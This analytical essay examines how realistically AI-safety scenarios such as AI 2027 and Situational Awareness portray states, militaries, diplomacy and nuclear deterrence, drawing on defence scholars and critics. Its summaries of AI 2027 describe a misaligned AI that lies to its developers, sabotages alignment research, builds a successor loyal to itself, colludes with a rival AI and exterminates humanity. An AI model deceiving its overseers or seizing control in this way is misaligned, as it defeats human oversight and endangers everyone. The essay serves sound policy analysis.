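# Military and diplomatic realism in AI-safety scenarios of AGI

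## The scenarios, their critics and what realism means here

Writers who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, have published long stories, with dates, about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at it. In these stories, AGI usually leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that begins once AI systems do AI research themselves.

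Governments play large parts in these scenarios. Presidents take over companies, spies steal trained models, armed forces gather around Taiwan, and diplomats fail to agree on a treaty or agree on a bad one. Scholars of war, analysts at institutes such as RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and serving or former officials have objected that the scenarios treat nuclear deterrence, allies, intelligence services, legislatures and crisis diplomacy superficially or inaccurately. The objection matters because the scenarios are also arguments. Their writers mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI, and they use rivalry between states to explain why nobody stops in time. If states would behave differently, that explanation may fail, or the danger may take another form.

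### AI 2027

The best known of the stories is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month narrative. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote their material to make it readable. These biographies, from the AI Futures Project's web edition, include no career in an army, a foreign ministry or an intelligence agency.

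The story follows two fictional companies. OpenBrain stands for whichever American company leads the field, with its rivals three to nine months behind, and DeepCent stands for its Chinese counterpart. OpenBrain bets on AI that speeds up AI research, and a multiplier measures the speedup in the story. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress (better methods for turning computing power into ability) in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Algorithms account for only about half of all AI progress, and more computing power, or compute, accounts for the other half, so a multiplier of ten speeds up overall progress about five times.

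OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026. In mid-2026 China's General Secretary, who has always distrusted software companies, decides he can no longer ignore the race. He begins to nationalise AI research and concentrates new chips in a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. Chinese intelligence prepares to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and expects only one chance.

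In January 2027 a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February China steals it. The President retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little harm because China's AI development zone has already cut its outside connections, and both countries move military assets around Taiwan. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By June AI has made the company's algorithmic progress ten times faster. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheaper model to the public. In August the White House grasps what is happening. Officials tighten export controls on chips, plan for the possible transfer of rival firms' data centres to OpenBrain, and ask the Pentagon how it would physically attack Chinese data centres. China would like an arms control treaty, but its overtures to American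 diplomats lead nowhere.

Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better than any human at AI research, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human speed. It is also misaligned: training has left it with goals other than those its makers specified, and it plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment research. In October a whistleblower passes their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments discover that Washington had shown them only obsolete models. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind, and the story splits at that decision.

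In the Race ending the committee votes six to four to carry on. By November Agent-4 has produced Agent-5, which works for Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. The General Secretary, frightened by his own experts' evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees. Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 for advice. During 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America, and both countries fill special economic zones with robot factories. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms build-up and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The agreement is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs at everyone else's expense. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost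 all of humanity with biological weapons.

In the Slowdown ending the same committee votes six to four the other way. Outside researchers join the project and establish that Agent-4 has been lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down and builds new models whose reasoning people can read in English. The company loses its lead because of the delay. To win it back, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, and moves most of the compute of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. China considers war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. In December 2027 diplomats weigh a pause, a merged research project and an international inspectorate, but none goes ahead. In February 2028 the President chooses the strategy "We win, they lose". An aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, follows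 in April. In July it makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, which is misaligned and willing to betray Beijing, and the two governments sign a public treaty that again puts a Consensus-1 on both countries' chips. Around 2030 a bloodless coup with drone support brings elections to China. Most countries join a world government under American control, and the few people who direct the AI hold more power than anyone has before.

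The endings differ in whether humans keep control of AI, but their diplomacy is very similar. In both, the superpowers arm against each other, and a pair of superintelligences settles the contest by designing a common successor. Neither ending includes a war, although AI Futures Project listed war, along with a deal and "effective surrender", as one of the ways a race to superintelligence can end.

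### What the authors claim for it

AI Futures Project hedges its scenario a good deal, and critics do not always report the hedges. It describes its goal as predictive accuracy but calls the task impossible, comparable to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It considers the attempt worthwhile anyway, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to game out a war over Taiwan. The writing was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments or firms, and by comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in the technical side of AI. The project names no military or diplomatic specialists, though some of the governance experts may well have had that background.

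The stated confidence in AI 2027 also falls as the story goes on. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend straight trend lines in compute, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. From 2027 AI speeds up its own development, and AI 2027 says progress from a good research engineer to an AI that beats all humans at everything could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. It warns of uncertainty again at the branch point, where it starts guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than any person, which it likens to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It favors slowing down over racing but does not recommend the Slowdown ending as a plan. In November 2025 the project added a note that, at publication, 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and its median estimates had been somewhat later.

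All of those straight lines concern technology. No trend in compute can explain the General Secretary's change of mind in 2026 or the President's refusal of a treaty in November 2027. Such steps rest on the games, the reviewers and the authors' judgement. Alexander states one of these judgements openly in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which he offers as his own opinion and not the team's. He expects events to move too fast for safety legislation, so that the outcome depends on a handful of company insiders. He allows that the national security state could object too, but "it doesn't seem like the sort of thing they would do". He gives no evidence for this. He may be right, but the claim matters a great deal, because in the scenario the American government has had military and intelligence staff inside OpenBrain's security team since February 2027.

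### Situational Awareness

In June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He had worked on the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems. He put AGI as early as 2027 and, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, superintelligence about a year later. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quoted his claim that the first country to get there would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage", with the survival of the free world at stake. He thought a lead of months could be enough. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay, records his analogy with the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years gave one side total dominance over a similarly sized enemy, and his suggestion that superintelligence might neutralise nuclear deterrents. He regarded China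 as a serious competitor, helped by careless American companies. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He expected Washington to wake up to AGI around 2027 and run its development as a government project, supported by a coalition of democracies and a nonproliferation regime.

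The two works share a chain of reasoning in which a small lead in AI becomes a large one, the large lead becomes military supremacy, and governments that see this coming race for it. They disagree about what government control would achieve. Aschenbrenner wants a sane chain of command under the state, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the small group in command as a danger in itself, which remains even in their happier ending.

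*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later comparison of the essay with events, found his dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls had run against the security response he expected. The weakness is in forecasting the decisions of states, which extrapolating trends cannot predict, and one would look for the same weakness in *AI 2027*. The verdict is early, though, because Aschenbrenner dates the government's awakening to 2027, which has not passed.

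### Who objects, and to what

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025), an article on the defence site War on the Rocks, divided the people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters believe that AGI is close and that the first country to reach it will gain a lasting, probably permanent, advantage. Webster put the company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk in this camp, along with some of the American national security community, including Ben Buchanan. Marathoners expect AI to spread unevenly across sectors, with no AGI by 2030 and perhaps none ever. He judged them the dominant camp among experts in both the United States and China, and counted China specialists such as Elsa Kania, Kyle Chan and Jordan Schneider among them. Skeptics, including Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus, think AGI is decades away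 if it comes at all and draw comparisons with the dot-com bubble. Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, advised Washington to run the marathon while staying ready to sprint.

Webster saw little public evidence that the Chinese state regarded an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that called for extreme measures, which makes the General Secretary's mid-2026 conversion in *AI 2027* less plausible. Public evidence cannot settle the matter, and he also cited Julian Gewirtz's point that China may be committed to AGI covertly. If the sprinters are right, Webster wrote, policymakers should expect Beijing to act aggressively, "even violently". On the premises of *AI 2027*, then, he expects a rougher world than the scenario depicts.

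Webster's camps sort people by how fast they expect AI to advance, not by how they expect governments to respond. A marathoner who dismisses *AI 2027* may reject its account of the technology but accept its portrayal of the White House. People in defence posts are not necessarily sceptical of fast AI progress. For example, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, argues that AGI could emerge within the decade and calls on the military profession to help the free world win the race to it.

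Some critics expect fast AI progress but reject the politics. Inference Magazine's reviewer of *AI 2027* thinks that AI research will at some point be automatable and that superhuman coders could appear at any time from 2027 to 2035. The reviewer argues that such coders might speed up research by somewhere between 20 per cent and a factor of three, rather than the factor of five the reviewer finds in the scenario's calculations, because experiments need compute however good the programmer is. The reviewer objects more strongly to the politics, calling the American leaders' behaviour "extremely unrealistic" because both great powers want a stable balance and the prospect of deterrence failing would terrify them. The reviewer also doubts that anyone on the Oversight Committee would be "jubilant", as the scenario describes, and objects that every country except the United States and China is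 a "background extra".

Some of these complaints depend on the technical dispute. The reviewer thinks other countries would know more about the state of AI because companies must sell their models to pay for research. That is a claim about the economics of AI companies, and someone who accepts the scenario's intelligence explosion has no reason to grant it. The complaint about jubilation is independent of the dispute. Even if Agent-5 worked exactly as written, one could still doubt that American officials would be delighted by the collapse of the nuclear balance.

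Some of the critics belong to the AI-safety community. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of that community's debate takes place, uses international-relations scholarship to criticize *Situational Awareness*. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove the existential threats of the twentieth century because a story about defending the nation, which licenses extraordinary measures and military force, won out over one about protecting humanity as a whole. The post accuses Aschenbrenner of retelling the national story and so helping to create the dangerous world he claims merely to describe. Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic quoted in Inference Magazine, made a similar charge against *AI 2027*. This may be a good reason not to publish a scenario, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is inaccurate, because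 a forecast that brings itself about turns out to be correct.

### Three meanings of realism

A defence analyst who calls a scenario unrealistic usually means that its governments, armed forces and diplomats don't act as real ones do, with their procedures, delays, fears and rivalries. The dispute over AGI scenarios is about this kind of realism, or fidelity, which can be confused with two other senses of the word.

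Realism is also the name of a school of international relations. Its members hold that states live without any authority above them and therefore compete for power and security, whatever their ideals. A story can follow that theory closely and still fail on fidelity, as one of Alexander's arguments shows. He argues that a state with nuclear weapons, facing a rival about to get them, must either strike now and win or give up its advantage, while the rival must surrender or gamble on destroying the other's programme. He thinks superintelligence would put America and China in the same position. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union in 1947, and Alexander calls the logic sound, but the American government did not strike. Alexander replies that superintelligence might offer a bloodless way to overthrow a rival regime, which would make restraint harder to justify. This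 has some force, but he is conceding that reasoning from power alone gave the wrong answer in the only case where it could be checked.

Aschenbrenner calls his own position "AGI Realism". In the closing part of *Situational Awareness*, he presents it as a third way between "doomers", who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and effective accelerationists, who want it to advance as fast as possible. It is a policy programme, and whether someone supports it is a separate question from how well they understand the Pentagon.

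### Kinds of gap, and a test

A scenario can fall short on fidelity in three ways. A matter may be *absent*. In *AI 2027*, for example, no government raises the alert level of its nuclear forces, even while China considers war. A matter may be *idle*, meaning that it appears in the text but does not affect what happens. In October 2027 European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in, but the summits never affect the committee's choice between its two courses. Or a matter may be *wrong*, as Inference Magazine considers the jubilant committee to be. A critic can identify the first two by reading the story, but needs evidence of how governments behave to call something wrong. Since no government has yet faced superintelligence, that evidence comes from older crises, exercises and the early politics of AI.

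An omission by itself shows little, because every scenario leaves things out. The test is to add the missing material and see whether the ending or its date changes. The scenario's pace of AI progress stays fixed, so that a disagreement about AI isn't mistaken for one about statecraft. The ending changes if different people or systems hold power at the close, or if the superpowers fight a war on the way there. The date changes if the same outcome comes sooner or later. If neither changes, the critic has improved the story without affecting its argument.

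The date and the ending are hard to separate. By September 2027 OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and DeepCent is two months behind. A delay of a few weeks, short by ordinary government standards, would use up much of that lead and could change what the committee is willing to do. The committee splits six to four, and two changed votes would turn the Race ending into the Slowdown ending. A court, an ally or a worried general could therefore change the ending by influencing two members in October 2027, even without the power to halt the programme.

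The same test gives critics far fewer grounds for objection after 2028. By then the AIs on both sides steer the negotiations and advise the leaders, so portraying the foreign ministry more realistically would probably change little. For that realism to matter, a critic would have to argue that officials would never have handed over so much control, and that objection applies to 2027, when they still have it.

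## Whether a lead in AI becomes military superiority

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, which is more than military superiority. In 2003, vastly superior American forces beat Iraq's within weeks, but Washington still could not settle how Iraq would be governed afterwards. Governments in the AI-safety scenarios race because they expect AI to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, or fear that the other side will gain one. By August 2027 in the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Beijing, two months behind, concludes that small differences in AI now will become critical gaps in military capability later.

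The reasoning behind those fears has four premises:

1. AI that does AI research speeds that research up, so a small lead in time becomes a large lead in ability.
2. More capable AI produces better weapons and better tools for attacking computers.
3. It does so fast enough that a lead of months becomes a large military gap before the rival can respond.
4. A large enough military gap lets the leader dictate terms.

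One can accept any of these and reject the next. Most critics do, and they stop at different places.

### Faster research and the wonder weapon

In August 2027 OpenBrain's AIs multiply the pace of its research by 25, and DeepCent's multiply theirs by 10. If both rates held for a month, OpenBrain would do 25 months of ordinary work and DeepCent would do 10. A two-month lag is alarming at those rates, because the gap would grow by 15 months of ordinary work in a single month.

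Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, doubts that such a process can produce AGI. He wrote in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (November 2025) that "the chances of AGI appearing in 2027 (or 2030 or 2041) are approximately zero". He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, and he grants that machines will continue to beat people at particular tasks. He bases his argument on the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay argues that today's models still cannot make moral and institutional commitments to a social world.

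Eleven months later that estimate looks far too confident. Lindsay noted that programmers at Anthropic already used its model Claude to help write software for later versions, but he called taking humans out of the process entirely "a big if". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that the length of task a model can complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

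None of this is AGI in Lindsay's sense, and the trend could stall. But someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2041 near zero needs a strong reason to expect fifteen years of failure. The fact that computers don't care about anything isn't obviously such a reason, because the scenario requires AI that is good at research, whether or not it cares.

Hardly anyone disputes that such AI would also help to design weapons, but people disagree about how good the weapons would be. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", a decisive capability that emerges suddenly and gives whoever has it first a significant advantage (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). His testimony drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd the month before. His example is an AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in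 enemy networks so well that it delivers a "splendid first cyber strike". Nuclear strategists used the phrase "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched. Mitre's cyber version would completely disable the victim's ability to strike back in cyberspace.

Mitre offered this as a possibility to plan for, and his own definition limits it. A state that loses its hackers still has its missiles, ships and soldiers, unless the same attack reaches those too. His next point also weakens the case for rushing. He told the senators that AGI might shift the general balance of power, but that the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. A country could therefore invent a wonder weapon and lose the benefit to a rival that fields it better. Senator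 Mike Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee, stressed speed at the hearing, saying that the Pentagon needed outside partners "moving at breakneck speed" (Washington Times, 2025).

The scenario writers also put cyberwarfare first. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects AI to scare people with hacking before it scares them with bioterrorism, partly because AI is improving so quickly at coding. In AI 2027, the Pentagon sees a critical advantage in Agent-2 as early as February 2027. No single copy quite matches the top human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands at once, and they find and use weaknesses before defenders can close them. Even so, the American cyberattacks that month fail against DeepCent's isolated site. Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that later models would do better, but better hacking is not much help against a computer with no connection to the outside. Isolation isn't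 a perfect defence, since Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, crossed such a gap on infected USB drives. But that was a long and careful operation against one plant, and it did not show that a whole country could be left defenceless.

### What the enemy does in reply

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes that AGI arrives and considers which military advantages it would bring. He claims no expertise on whether it is near. An AGI would probably make better decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones, but he thinks both advantages are easy to overstate.

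Better decisions help less than one might expect because enemies learn to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random wins, on average, a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws a third, however clever the opponent. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, applies the same idea to generals in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). If a general picks the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, no AGI can know the direction before the order goes out.

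Weisiger's historical case is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but they took an enormous risk. If French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner and sent forces towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the best available plan, but that plan would still have been risky. Because today's AI combines impressive problem-solving with strange basic failures, Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots when armies first deploy it, and enemies to search for them.

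Randomising protects a side only if it has several good options. If one air force is thirty years behind the other, all its options are bad, and choosing among them at random will not prevent its defeat. Weisiger and Fearon's argument from unpredictability is persuasive about clever generalship, but the scenarios mostly rely on better equipment.

Weisiger draws on the war in Ukraine, where both sides invested in jammers and netting as drones became more important. He argues that any system that gives one side an advantage becomes a target for the other, and that firepower between modern armies is so heavy that no system survives for long. An army built around AGI would therefore need constant replacements, and the speed of resupply would limit what it could do. Massing troops for a breakthrough invites their destruction, while dispersed and concealed defenders can give up ground to gain time.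 An AGI might find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects those losses to be substantial. He also thinks that many of the benefits of speed will come from AI well short of AGI, and that advanced AI will make well-supplied defensive positions harder to take. Both would narrow the gap between an AGI-equipped army and another modern one.

His evidence comes from wars between armies of roughly the same technological generation. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison assumes a lead of 20 to 30 years, which would be a different sort of contest. Whether a lead of a few months in AI could produce a gap that large depends on how much AI speeds up military technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that powerful AI could make scientific discovery ten or even a hundred times faster. At ten times the normal pace, a country would need a lead of two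 to three years to get 20 to 30 years ahead. At a hundred times, it would need two and a half to four months, and the two-month lead in *AI 2027* would amount to about 17 years.

So the argument can work in theory, but only near the top of Amodei's range, and the arithmetic is too favorable because it treats a design as a squadron. People still have to test the aircraft, build the factories, train the crews and replace losses, and the story's AI research multipliers don't measure how quickly any of that happens. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' own scenario, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's models in late 2026.

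### Everyone else's defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that *AI 2027* leaves out defensive responses like Weisiger's jammers and nets. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they were. The scenario also has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that if technology has come that far, some of it should be protecting people.

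Buterin tests this on the biological attack that kills almost everyone in the Race ending. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four. Sensors that tell people at once when they are infected might cut it by three, and stronger immune defences in the airways by one and a half. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. Each person with measles, among the most contagious diseases known, infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would stop it from spreading. These factors are rough guesses, which Buterin qualifies with "perhaps". He adds that constant genetic sequencing of the air would make it hard for a pathogen to spread unnoticed. Even partial protection could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it might not risk an attack that would probably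 fail in part.

For this defence to work, Buterin argues, local authorities that are not puppets of the leading AI must run physical security. The leading AI must also be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not have persuaded everyone that defence is unnecessary. Many pessimists think defence against hacking and persuasion is hopeless. Buterin thinks that software developers with strong AI would find their own bugs before release, so cybersecurity would favour the defender in the long run. If a hundred million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he suggests, then superintelligence may be much weaker than Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine. Against persuasion, he wants people to check what they are told with their own AI, which would run on their own machines and be only slightly weaker than the persuader.

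*AI 2027* gives reasons why defenders lack these tools. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. America's closest intelligence allies get limited access to Agent-3 only in August 2027, and the trailing American companies are about six months behind. In the Race ending, the Chinese AI that might have protected China makes a bargain with the American one. Buterin answers that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. This assumes that the second strongest is independent and not far behind, and he concedes that defence is unrealistic "where one actor gets very far ahead" and nobody else keeps up. He concludes that governments should want the technology to spread, and that racing to create one dominant AI is itself dangerous. This is advice for avoiding a very large lead, and doesn't show that *AI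 2027* is wrong to expect one.

### Whether superiority lets the leader dictate

Lindsay argues that even a war fought with AI "is still a costly bargaining process". On this view, which many scholars of war share, states fight when they cannot agree on a settlement, and the fighting shows how much each will suffer to get its way. Even if the gap becomes large and AI makes killing easier for one side, the other may still be willing to die. A state whose nuclear forces survive can also do intolerable damage to even the strongest attacker.

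States and movements without nuclear weapons have held out too. Most wars are limited, meaning a government commits only part of its strength, for particular aims, and stops when those aims no longer seem worth further fighting. In the Afghan war, the United States had an economy more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's and better weapons of every kind than its opponents. It spent around two trillion dollars over twenty years and withdrew in 2021, and the Taliban returned to power. Better weapons would probably have changed little, because the United States could already win almost any battle. It lacked the will to make the effort a complete victory required, and perhaps any clear idea of what one would look like. Weisiger likewise thinks that insufficient military capacity was not what stopped the United States from imposing its preferred form of government in Afghanistan and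 Iraq. He expects AGI to make occupation harder in one respect, since people who suspect that every message is machine propaganda may resist more stubbornly.

The usual reply is that superintelligence would make war so easy that even a limited commitment would bring victory. That may be true of battles. Afghanistan is also a poor model for the superpower contest of 2027, in which both governments believe their survival is at stake and would hold little back. The leading country might also demand much less than the right to govern its rival, such as the closure of the rival's AI programme. Afghanistan is more relevant to the Slowdown ending, where a coup with drone support brings elections to China. Twenty years of overwhelming military superiority failed to secure a lasting change of regime in Afghanistan, a country of about 40 million people, and China has 1.4 billion.

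Lindsay has a further reason to doubt that AI will settle wars. Soldiers describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can do much of the observing, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data with predictions. But he argues that judgement guides the whole cycle, and that judgement includes goals, values and what is worth dying for, which remain as human as they were in the Bronze Age. Even if most of this is true, it doesn't help his case much, because a president can supply the goals and let AI do everything else. The argument for superiority doesn't require the AI to have values of its own. In the Race ending, leaders come to rely on Agent-5 for judgement as well, and they are wrong to trust it.

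### A difference in kind

Most of the evidence so far comes from wars between humans, so defenders of the scenarios can say that it proves little. No army has ever faced an opponent more intelligent than everyone on its own side. In the summary of AI 2027, millions of superintelligences with superhuman skill in strategy, hacking and weapons development carry out tasks beyond human comprehension, and their goals determine the future.

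Ben Zweibelson, who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command and was writing in a personal capacity, makes the military version of this reply in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that conventional strategic frameworks will fail. A nuclear weapon does only what its designers built it to do, whereas an AGI could change its own purpose. In Western doctrine, which he traces to Clausewitz, armies fight until one society loses the will to go on, and Zweibelson sees no reason for a superintelligence to fight that way. He describes a "phantasmal war" of untraceable cyberattacks, collapsing markets and convincing fakes, in which a society loses its shared sense of what is real while its soldiers remain in their barracks. If he is right, jammers and nets would not protect against the kind of attack a superintelligence would make.

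Zweibelson supports this only with analogies and short fictional scenes. In one analogy, interwar Germany receives a century of technical progress in about a decade and invades Poland in 1938 with stealth bombers and fighters like the F-35. Zweibelson considers the objection that other European countries might have had equivalent equipment, and replies that the first to reach AGI will be the first to exploit it. This assumes that the first can exploit it before the others follow, which is the point in dispute. He also doesn't explain how Germany would get the factories to build the bombers.

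Elsewhere in the article, he thinks that if America reached AGI in early 2028 with China three to six months behind, that lead might not be enough, though it would be longer than the one in *AI 2027*. Like Aschenbrenner, he would prefer one or two years. He has these doubts even though he believes that AGI is more powerful than nuclear weapons and may give its first owner an immediate and unprecedented advantage.

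The claim that superintelligence differs in kind is also very hard to test, and Lindsay argues that claims of this sort can contradict each other and so support any conclusion. His example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, which describes AI as both a key source of order in the world and a destabilising force. It also describes leaders who cannot trust their best intelligence and machines that kill with little uncertainty. In logic, a contradiction proves anything. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true, and if P is also false, then Q must be true, whatever Q is.

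The logic is sound, but the charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks. AI could bring certainty to one side and confusion to the other without contradiction, and *AI 2027* presents utopia and extinction as alternative outcomes. The closest it comes to an inconsistency is one Buterin found, that medicine can cure ageing but people still can't filter the air.

Fearon makes a stronger version of the complaint, calling the habit "AGI Calvinball" after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If a writer may credit AGI with any power that physics permits, the threats are infinite and no policy can protect against them. Racing would also make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers. This is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win, than for Kokotajlo and colleagues,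 who share the worry about whoever is in charge.

Fearon argues that an AGI will lack the information to predict single events that arise from complex processes, such as whether a war between America and China would turn nuclear. It could run simulations, but with no real cases to check them against, officials would find it hard to tell whether its forecasts were better than their own. A president considering a disarming attack would have to trust a plan that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon judges neither the wonder weapon nor the broader shift in the balance of power that RAND describes likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

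### The premise that carries the dispute

The dispute is about whether a lead of months would become a large military gap before the rival could respond. All of these critics except Lindsay are willing to suppose, at least for the sake of argument, that AI becomes very powerful, and nobody denies that it would improve weapons. Whether the leader could then dictate terms depends mostly on the size of the gap. The gap Zweibelson imagines would leave the loser with almost no say, while the one Weisiger expects would give the leader a better army but leave most of the usual difficulties of using it.

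Critics who doubt that a lead in AI becomes military superiority have the stronger case on anything that people must manufacture, deploy and replace, because the scenarios describe fast research but include very little about fast production. Hacking and persuasion are harder to judge. Software can cross a border in seconds, and the failure of past cyberattacks to disable a society, even in Ukraine, is only moderate evidence about what far more capable attackers could do.

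Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. Weisiger likewise expects military AI to be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims for it. Members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* who believed Weisiger would have found DeepCent's two-month lag much less frightening, and might have voted to stop using Agent-4. If none of them knew his argument, the vote would have gone the same way even if he was right. The deaths that follow in the Race ending depend only on both countries having handed their decisions to AI, not on either gaining superiority over the other.

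## Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state can limit what a much stronger rival demands of it if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. The ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker is called a second-strike capability. If both sides have one, starting a nuclear war is suicidal, a situation known as mutual assured destruction.

Governments protect these forces by hiding them, moving them, burying them and keeping several kinds. The United States has missiles in underground silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also mount missiles on trucks, which the United States never did because Americans would not tolerate nuclear weapons on their highways. The American government declared a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. The Pentagon's annual report on China's armed forces, published in December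 2025, put the Chinese stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If only a tenth of the current Chinese stockpile survived an attack, about 60 warheads would remain, and even if only half of those could reach America, no president could treat the result as a victory.

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, argue that this limit would outlast a large lead in AI. They made the argument in a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the future of mutual assured destruction and explained it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, Winter-Levy said, disputes depend less on who is stronger than on who will accept a higher risk of escalation. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's,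 and America and South Korea together are about a thousand times as wealthy as North Korea, yet Washington cannot dictate to Moscow or Pyongyang on the matters they care about most, such as territory and regime survival.

The stronger side cannot escape this by making nuclear threats of its own. According to an article on War on the Rocks, carrying out such a threat against a state with a secure second strike would bring nuclear retaliation, so the target has little reason to believe the threat. A leader can still raise the risk of war step by step and hope the other side gives way first, but the weaker state can do that too. Horowitz (2026) concludes in the *Texas National Security Review* that the effect on stability of integrating AI into nuclear forces will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities.

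### The question in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, American defence officials begin in August 2027 to seriously consider several possibilities that were hypothetical a year earlier, the first of which is "What if AI undermines nuclear deterrence?" Diplomats drafting ideas for an AI arms control treaty wonder whether America and China could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to overturn deterrence. *AI 2027* answers neither question, and Washington prefers increasing its lead to negotiating.

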